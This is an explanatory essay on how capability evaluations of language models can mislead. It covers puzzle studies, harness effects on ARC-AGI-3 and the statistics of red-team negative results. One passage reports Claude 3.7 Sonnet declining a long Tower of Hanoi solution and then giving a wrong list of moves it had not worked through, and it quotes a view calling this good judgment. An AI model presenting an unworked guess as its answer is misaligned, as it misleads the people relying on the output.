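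Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning. Their figures are enough to call a model unreliable at a puzzle, but they do not show that it could never solve it. A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 11% (at the usual 95% confidence level).

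### Objections to the test

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was a short "Comment" that originally listed Claude Opus as its first author. A later version dropped the model's name because the site that hosts the paper does not allow AI authors. Alex Lawsen later said he had not meant the paper as a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him calling it "obvious satire", and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg added that the paper still found real problems with the Apple study. Readers can check its individual points without knowing how seriously Lawsen meant them.

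A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so the 4,095 moves for twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks need about 82,000. A model limited to 64,000 tokens therefore could not write out the thirteen-disk solution, and the original study included towers of that size. But models also failed at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. The first version of the Comment claimed that the limit explained those failures too, assuming that a model had to repeat its whole list at every step. Lawsen withdrew this claim in the later version and accepted that most of the collapses came well before the limit.

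Models may also have declined the task. When Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test with towers of nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full solution would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves that it had not worked through. This would explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. Chan, as quoted by The Decoder, calls this "evidence of good judgment". Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, so they would have discarded an outright refusal. They would have counted a hasty guess in the right format as a failure, although it might not count as an attempt under Harding and Sharadin's definition. Chan observed this behaviour in only one model on one puzzle, and only at sizes above the point where accuracy first fell.

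The clearest flaw was that the original study included River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross without breaking the rules. The study scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have received zero.

Lawsen found a smaller mismatch in Blocks World. Apple's researchers told models to find the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows, although a nearly shortest one can be found quickly. A model that followed the instruction literally was attempting a harder task than the one the researchers scored. The prompt in Apple's revised paper requires only a sequence that reaches the goal.

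Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the fifteen-disk tower. He reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. The models could therefore produce a correct general method for a puzzle whose moves they could not list. They may have recalled the method rather than worked it out, since Tower of Hanoi programs are a standard textbook exercise and probably occur many times in the training data.

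### Apple's replies

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. Their main reply is that models fail long before length becomes a problem. The reasoning models began to break down at seven or eight disks, and with eight disks they typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. They also failed Checker Jumping when the solution took 24 moves. Token limits and reluctance to write a long answer do not plausibly explain failures on solutions this short.

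Another objection was that models choose tokens partly at random, so a long answer has many chances to include a random mistake. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It failed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine. The difference was much larger in Blocks World, where R1 failed at four blocks without randomness, but with it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not fail completely until thirty blocks.

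This result rules out random token choice as the main cause, but accumulated errors could still be the cause, because a model that always picks its most probable token can be wrong at some steps. A single setting can also change a test's conclusion, since someone who tested R1 only without randomness might have reported that it could not rearrange four blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues also defend withholding tools. They compare it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether they understand the method. They also ask how a model that cannot carry out steps reliably could be trusted to write complex code, though for Tower of Hanoi, at least, the models did write working code. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model apart from the software it normally runs with. As with multiplication and calculators,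 the answer depends on whether the question is about the network or the whole system.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, defended the study and mocked people who had shared the Comment as though it were serious. He noted that computer programs had solved the eight-disk tower by about 1957, yet modern language models still broke down on it. He considers the failures a new case of distribution shift, in which a system is given problems unlike those it was trained on, and says he has been documenting this weakness in neural networks since 1998. His explanation fits the River Crossing results fairly well. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that models fail with three pairs, yet solve much longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles, because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi results less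 well, since that puzzle and its solution are both very common on the web.

### A replication with smaller steps and solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials per setting. Because they tested a different model, their results show whether the pattern holds more widely but do not directly check Apple's figures.

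Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested models on Tower of Hanoi without requiring a long answer. Each request gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves, and the next request continued from the resulting position. According to The Decoder, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks but failed at about eight, close to where the models Apple tested had broken down. Output length therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the researchers conclude that part of the problem lies in the models themselves. They also found that the number of tokens per request rose with the size of the tower and then dropped once the puzzle was too hard, even though each request asked for only a few moves.

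In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves and shared a record of the game. This version did worse, with failures starting at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal. Scoring only success or failure would group these trials with those that ended in an illegal move, even though fixing the first problem requires detecting repetition and fixing the second requires following the rules more accurately.

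The Spanish group tested River Crossing using only puzzles that have a solution. Any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds at least four people, but at most five pairs can cross with a three-person boat and three pairs with a two-person boat. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, and it also used the most tokens on them.

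The larger puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs row across, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Each actor always stays with their agent, so the routine cannot break a rule. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. A boat that holds three people cannot carry two pairs, so the solver has to search for one of a small number of valid sequences. The result shows that a 2025 model could follow a long, regular routine in writing without a mistake, but it is weaker evidence about the model's ability to plan.

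Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the puzzles it received in which the boat holds two. Apple based its reply about early failure on a three-pair puzzle that uses the same size of boat. The failure at 11 moves may therefore have been a weakness of the particular models Apple tested, which would make it a contingent limit.

### How small errors add up

Some of the collapse in accuracy is what one would expect from any system that makes occasional mistakes. The simple model of errors in long multiplications applies here too: if each move is right with probability *p*, regardless of the others, then all *n* moves are right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For Tower of Hanoi this gives the following success rates:

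| Chance that a single move is right | Five disks (31 moves) | Eight disks (255 moves) | Ten disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A system that gets each move right 99% of the time would do very well on a test of single moves but would almost never finish a ten-disk tower. The length of task that a system completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes that length ten times greater, from about 690 steps to about 6,900 in the last two rows of the table.

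The puzzle's design makes the decline look more sudden than it is. Adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 90% of towers at one size would solve about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Plotted against the number of disks, these rates look like the collapse of an ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

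But a constant error rate does not fully explain Apple's results. If the first mistake on an eight-disk tower comes at around move 40, the model makes roughly one error every 40 moves. At that rate it would solve fewer than half of the five-disk towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its moves must have become less accurate as the puzzles grew. Shojaee and colleagues also noticed that Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

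One possible reason is that the model stops working through the puzzle and guesses, as Chan saw. Another is that a long answer fills the model's input with earlier moves, which could make it harder to keep track of where the disks are. The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent, but someone copying a long list by hand may spot some of their errors and go back.

### A million steps without an error

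Correcting some of a system's mistakes can make it much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a system gets 99.9% of steps right, and a checker catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, which the system then corrects. The error rate falls from one step in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the chance of finishing 1,023 steps correctly rises from 36% to 90%.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used a form of error correction to solve the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Their program called the model separately for each move and gave it only the information it needed for that move.

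Every call to the model included the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it had not moved on the previous turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. The model did not have to find a strategy, plan ahead or remember anything. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, meaning the ability to carry out a known procedure, and left the ability to devise one for later work.

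At each step the program asked for several answers and accepted one when it had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, then the right answer wins a race to be *k* votes ahead with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* at 99.9%, the chance of completing the whole task changes as follows:

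| Lead needed to win the vote | 1,023 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One vote (the first answer wins) | 36% | Practically zero |
| Two votes | 99.9% | 35% |
| Three votes | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Going from a thousand steps to a million raises the required lead by only one vote. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. This depends on dividing the task into small pieces. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

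Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one, and if the model does not keep making the same mistake at the same step. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, GPT-4.1 mini got no step wrong in both. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000, but those above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, often because the model got confused and argued in circles.

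One step still took 18 votes. In the incorrect answers, the model read one peg from the wrong end and treated its bottom disk, number 14, as the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but if this mistake had been more common than the correct reading, more votes would not have helped.

When GPT-4.1 mini and the other models in the Cognizant study saw only one step at a time, their error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased. This suggests that the models in Apple's study became less accurate on larger towers because they had to produce the whole solution in one answer. However, the Cognizant study mostly used different models and gave them a different strategy.

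The million-step result came from a model combined with ordinary software that divided the task, counted votes and carried the position from one step to the next. It does not refute Apple's narrower finding that a model asked for a complete solution in a single answer will fail. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which important tasks people can divide this finely. In an early test on multiplication, a version of their system that proposed its own way of dividing each problem solved all the five-digit by five-digit products and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Many everyday tasks, such as deciding what a contract ought to include, have no agreed list of small steps with one right answer each.

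The models in all these puzzle experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed. In multiplication tests that Mohsenvand ran in 2026, three current models correctly multiplied every pair of twenty-digit numbers in a single answer without tools. By the schoolbook method, each of these problems takes 400 single-digit products as well as the additions. Multiplication is a different task from Tower of Hanoi and does not test planning, but the results show that the best models can now carry out several hundred dependent steps in writing on at least some tasks.

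### Changing the question

Another kind of controlled test keeps a problem's difficulty roughly constant and changes details that should not matter. If a model solves the original but not the altered version, it may have memorised the original or learned a shortcut that happens to work on it. Some of the same Apple researchers had used this method a year earlier in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from a popular set of grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

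Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest lost very little. Scores also varied from one set of versions to the next. Another test added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the question mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% for the weakest model on this test, and by about 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, then among the best. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating patterns of reasoning from their training data and could not reason logically.

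Some of the variation was to be expected from chance alone. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time, its scores on sets of 100 questions will typically differ from 80 by about four points, and over fifty sets the lowest and highest may well be around 71 and 89. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*. They also pointed out that the new versions sometimes used larger numbers than the originals, so part of the fall in scores could come from harder arithmetic.

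The test with irrelevant remarks is more convincing because the drops were too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is still open to dispute. Schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a word problem, since the numbers in school exercises nearly always matter, and few people would say that these children cannot reason. Researchers would need to give the same questions to people to show that the weakness is unique to language models.

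A later paper, *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), made more demanding alterations. It rewrote 279 hard competition-style problems so that they looked much like the originals but needed a different method. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and some models applied the old method even though it no longer worked. This weakness is worrying for anyone whose problem resembles a standard one but differs in an important detail. It is much milder than an inability to reason, however, since o1-mini still solved most of the altered problems.

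Marcus cites similar evidence from new problems. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to exclude anything the models had already seen, models scored zero on the hardest problems. He also mentions a test that he and Ernest Davis had discussed, in which performance dropped sharply when models were given questions from a mathematics contest within hours of the event, before developers could train on them. The problems were both new and very hard, and either could explain the low scores. Researchers would need scores on old problems of equal difficulty to separate the two causes. Newness alone was not enough to make the best models fail, since Google DeepMind announced in July 2025, a month after Marcus wrote, that a version of Gemini had solved five of the six new problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

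### Test sets made from a model's own mistakes

Researchers sometimes build a test by having people write questions while watching a particular model's answers, then keeping only the questions it gets wrong. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but Bowman (2022) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that scores on them are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Underclaiming is his term for reporting systems as less capable than they are.

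Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly. If researchers collect the 500 it got wrong and test it on those, it scores zero. A model that answered only 60% correctly would also score zero on its own mistakes. Selecting questions this way guarantees a score of zero, however capable the model is.

Comparisons between models can be misleading too. If a second model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it would correctly answer about 450 of the 500 questions that the first model got wrong. It would then appear far stronger, even though it is weaker overall. A model closely related to the first would share many of its mistakes and do badly on the set, even if it were better overall. Bowman notes that one could build the same kind of test for a person. Even an expert will sometimes differ from the majority on questions where careful people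 disagree, and on a test made up only of the questions where that happened, the expert would score zero.

Collections of chatbot blunders on social media have the same problem, since people rarely post the questions a model got right. These collections would be more informative if people also reported how many questions it took to find the failures. A list of twenty mistakes could come from 25 attempts or from 10,000, and the error rates would be very different. In the Cognizant experiment, GPT-4.1 mini got roughly half its answers wrong on the step that needed 18 votes. A test made from that step alone would have made the model seem unable to read a list of disks, although it was normally wrong about once in a thousand moves.

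## Telling a missing ability from a failed test

The argument over Apple's puzzles was largely about whether the models lacked an ability or something in the test kept them from showing it. Evaluators can often find out which by changing one suspected cause at a time and rerunning the test.

### Causes of failure outside the ability

Psychologists routinely make this kind of check. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may not mind the mark. Millière and Rathkopf observe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that researchers rarely make such allowances for language models. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it memorised the answers, but when it does badly, they often conclude at once that it lacks the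 ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this habit comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human qualities, but they still consider it a bias.

They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. One is an extra demand that the test makes. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.) Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in performance as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

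The reply that a model failed because of extra parts of the task could excuse any failure if used freely, since every task has parts that someone could call extra. It is more convincing if evaluators say beforehand which parts belong to the ability, then supply the others and see whether the model succeeds.

How much a model can compute before it answers also affects whether it passes a test. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing many times without writing anything down. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model preferred "jars" for the blank after a few repetitions, but preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The question and the model's trained weights were the same each time, so the wrong answer did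 not show that the model could not solve the problem.

The third factor is interference inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network developed a general method for these sums but still did badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them. The researchers found the method by examining the network's internal workings, and no change of prompt would have revealed it. Millière and Rathkopf consider this kind of examination the most direct way to check for auxiliary factors, but they caution that a mechanism found inside a network may contribute little to what the network does.

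They also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a task differently from a person. A network might learn a method of addition that no human uses and still add any two numbers correctly, whereas a table of memorised sums would fail on any sum it did not contain. On this view, a difference between human and machine methods matters only if it makes the machine's method less general. This partly answers Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who stress that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Evaluators still need to test whether the unfamiliar process works on new cases.

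### Prompted judgments and direct probabilities

Many claims about what models know of grammar are based on asking them. A researcher types two sentences, asks which is better English, and marks the reply. To answer correctly, the model has to both know the grammar and report that knowledge when asked. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with measuring the probabilities a model assigns to text, which doesn't require the model to report what it knows.

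A researcher with access to a model's next-word probabilities can compare them directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researcher can also quote the same words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same result if the model could report its own probabilities perfectly.

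Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models: three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters, and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models had to:

- predict the last word of a sentence, using simple factual sentences and news stories published after the models' training;
- choose the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview";
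- judge single sentences, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied";
- compare the two sentences of such a pair side by side.

Each experiment used the direct measurement and three styles of prompt. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given an instruction. The further a prompt was from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when the prompt showed them both sentences. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad result on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

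They tested only three styles of prompt and gave no worked examples, and their models are now several generations old. They had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release those models' probabilities. OpenAI also removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Outside researchers therefore often cannot make this check on a commercial model.

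Measuring probabilities directly also has a weakness, since a sentence can be probable without being grammatical. The linguist Roni Katzir asked GPT-4 to continue "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" with either "are" or "destroys". It chose the common word "are", although the subject is one duck. Hu and Levy reduce this problem by comparing nearly identical sentences that differ mainly in grammar. Probabilities are the better measure for studying what a network learned from text, but a grammar checker needs a model that gives the right verdict when asked.

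### Comparing people and models fairly

Comparisons with people can also mislead, because the people and the models may not take the same test. Millière and Rathkopf give an example with nested sentences such as "The keys that the man who the dogs like holds are rusty", in which the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", many words earlier. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the test sentences with no preparation.

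Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts as a counterpart to the training the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few examples are little material from which to learn English agreement, which weakens the objection that they taught the models the construction rather than explaining the task. That objection would also apply to the people's training.

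Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects this kind of allowance for language models. People stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but given time they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. They know the rule but run short of working memory. Katzir sees no such gap between knowledge and performance in language models, and writes that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". He asked GPT-3.5 about a similar sentence, and it replied that the sentence was nonsensical. When he told it to think a bit longer, it repeated its answer.

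Hu and Levy read him as saying that a model's architecture, weights and input fully determine its probabilities, and that the model computes them in full every time. This is correct but incomplete. A model does not get tired or distracted, so a critic can fairly ask anyone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor to name the factor and show its effect.

But Katzir also claims that more time and resources do not help the model, which his experiment does not show. GPT-3.5 answered the request to think longer with a short apology, so it did hardly any more computing. Models that do get more computation often improve. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 experiment in which one model's scores on hard mathematics and science questions rose as the researchers let it write longer working. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems explain why written steps can help. Katzir's main argument, that models are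 bad theories of human language, does not depend on his claim about time and resources. It concerns what a learner can pick up from as much language as a child hears, and he says a larger model's success would not change it.

A generous test has the opposite risk, that a model succeeds by a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who passes an exam by cheating. Every kind of help raises the risk. Examples may give away a pattern in the answers, and a tool may do the part of the task that the evaluator wanted to test. Evaluators therefore need to check successes as well as failures, because they will overrate models if they question only failures and underrate them if they question only successes. One way to check a success is Harding and Sharadin's method of altering the input to see whether the answer changes when it should.

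### Steps in bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, usually goes from cheap changes to expensive ones:

1. **Prompt.** State the task clearly, try several wordings and ask for an answer in a form the model handles well.
2. **Examples.** Put a few solved cases in the prompt, as Lampinen did.
3. **More computing.** Let the model write longer working, or take several answers and choose by vote.
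4. **Tools.** Supply a calculator, a search engine or a way to run code.
5. **Harness.** Change what the surrounding software remembers, how it divides the task and when it checks the work, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the twenty-disk tower.
6. **Fine-tuning.** Train the model further on the task or on similar ones.

Each step also changes what a success would show. If a model succeeds after a clearer prompt, the old prompt probably caused the failure. If it succeeds with a tool, the result shows what the model and the tool can do together. If it succeeds after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the skill.

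*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its full ability. A model that fails a test may later pass with further training, a better harness or a new way of using it. The paper makes an exception for misuse by people, where an evaluator only needs to consider what people could get the model to do. A team that tries harder than any likely user would have fairly good evidence about that.

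### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The harness made an especially large difference in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard, and people can solve all the games.

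OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes slow and confused attempts at the games by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes them to two features of the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

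OpenAI reran the public games with the model's reasoning kept and with compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the rerun also measured the memory limit in tokens rather than characters, though OpenAI says this made little difference.

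ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on games that it does not publish. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before acting:

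| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

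The two famous figures are each the best in their column, but they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, max, the gap is 35.9 points. In the Standard column, more effort mostly helps, but Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. The gains also shrink at the highest settings, where the scores go from 54.8% to 59.3% to 62.7%. An evaluator who varied only the effort might have concluded that Astra was approaching its limit, although it scored above 96% with a different harness and no reasoning. A plateau is therefore evidence about the variable the evaluator changed.

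Each score has a different use. The Standard score is best for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for that reason, and also believes that a future artificial general intelligence ought to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The shared interface may still suit some models better than others, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when software deletes that reasoning.

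The Provider Adapter score better predicts what a customer would get from Astra with the settings its developer recommends. It also seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at max effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This higher score is also the relevant one for the claim that Astra cannot learn an unfamiliar game without instructions, because that claim covers every setup and one good setup is enough to refute it. Keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't give it outside information about the games.

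Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work outside a benchmark.

Confusion arises when people compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the technology news site had published without a caveat. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement from one model to the next was large, but the popular comparison overstated it because part of the gap came from the software around the model.

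ARC Prize tried a third setup, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, claim that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The vendor's comparison holds only if both runs used the same games and the harness contained no help specific to those games.

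### What a run of failures proves

Suppose evaluators have settled on a setup, and the model fails every time. The number of trials then limits how low they can say the success rate is. If the model's true chance of success on each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

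(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate consistent with the result (95% bound) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
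| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 trials with no successes, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the test.

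Even a low success rate can matter a great deal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, someone who can recognise a correct answer and tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur works at the research lab of a security firm. The mathematics is standard, but the paper usefully calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise nearly 14-fold. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises those odds only about 1.3-fold. A test that gives good evidence about common behaviour can therefore be almost worthless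 for assessing rare behaviour.

The formula also assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. A model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 25 prompts per template and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. As a rough guide, 299 such prompts count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 3%. A hundred messages from an expert who adapts each one to the previous reply count as a single trial.

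More trials also don't extend the result beyond the tasks and setup in the sample. OpenAI describes an ARC-AGI-3 game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels in a harness that kept and compacted its reasoning. A thousand failed runs in the official harness would have correctly put the success rate there below 0.3%, but that limit wouldn't have applied to the other harness. Similarly, results from test questions in English set no limit on performance in Welsh unless there is some reason to think the model performs similarly in both languages. Even within the sample, the bound is on the average success rate, so a model with a 1% success rate might fail on 99 kinds of task and always succeed on the hundredth.

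A positive control makes a negative result more informative. The evaluator runs the same procedure on a model known to have the ability, to see how often the procedure detects it. Kaur gives an example in which a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Getting no harmful responses to about 4,400 fixed prompts would have the same effect if dangerous models responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Kaur writes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

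### Negative findings from tests that are too small

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, require evaluators to demonstrate that a model lacks an ability. An evaluator picks a worrying success rate, assumes that the model reaches it, and declares the ability absent only if the results would then be very unlikely. When they applied this standard to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside their negative findings. Kaur's survey suggests that this problem is common. The largest of eight test suites had 2,100 items, so even a perfect result on it could not rule out a rate of 0.1%.

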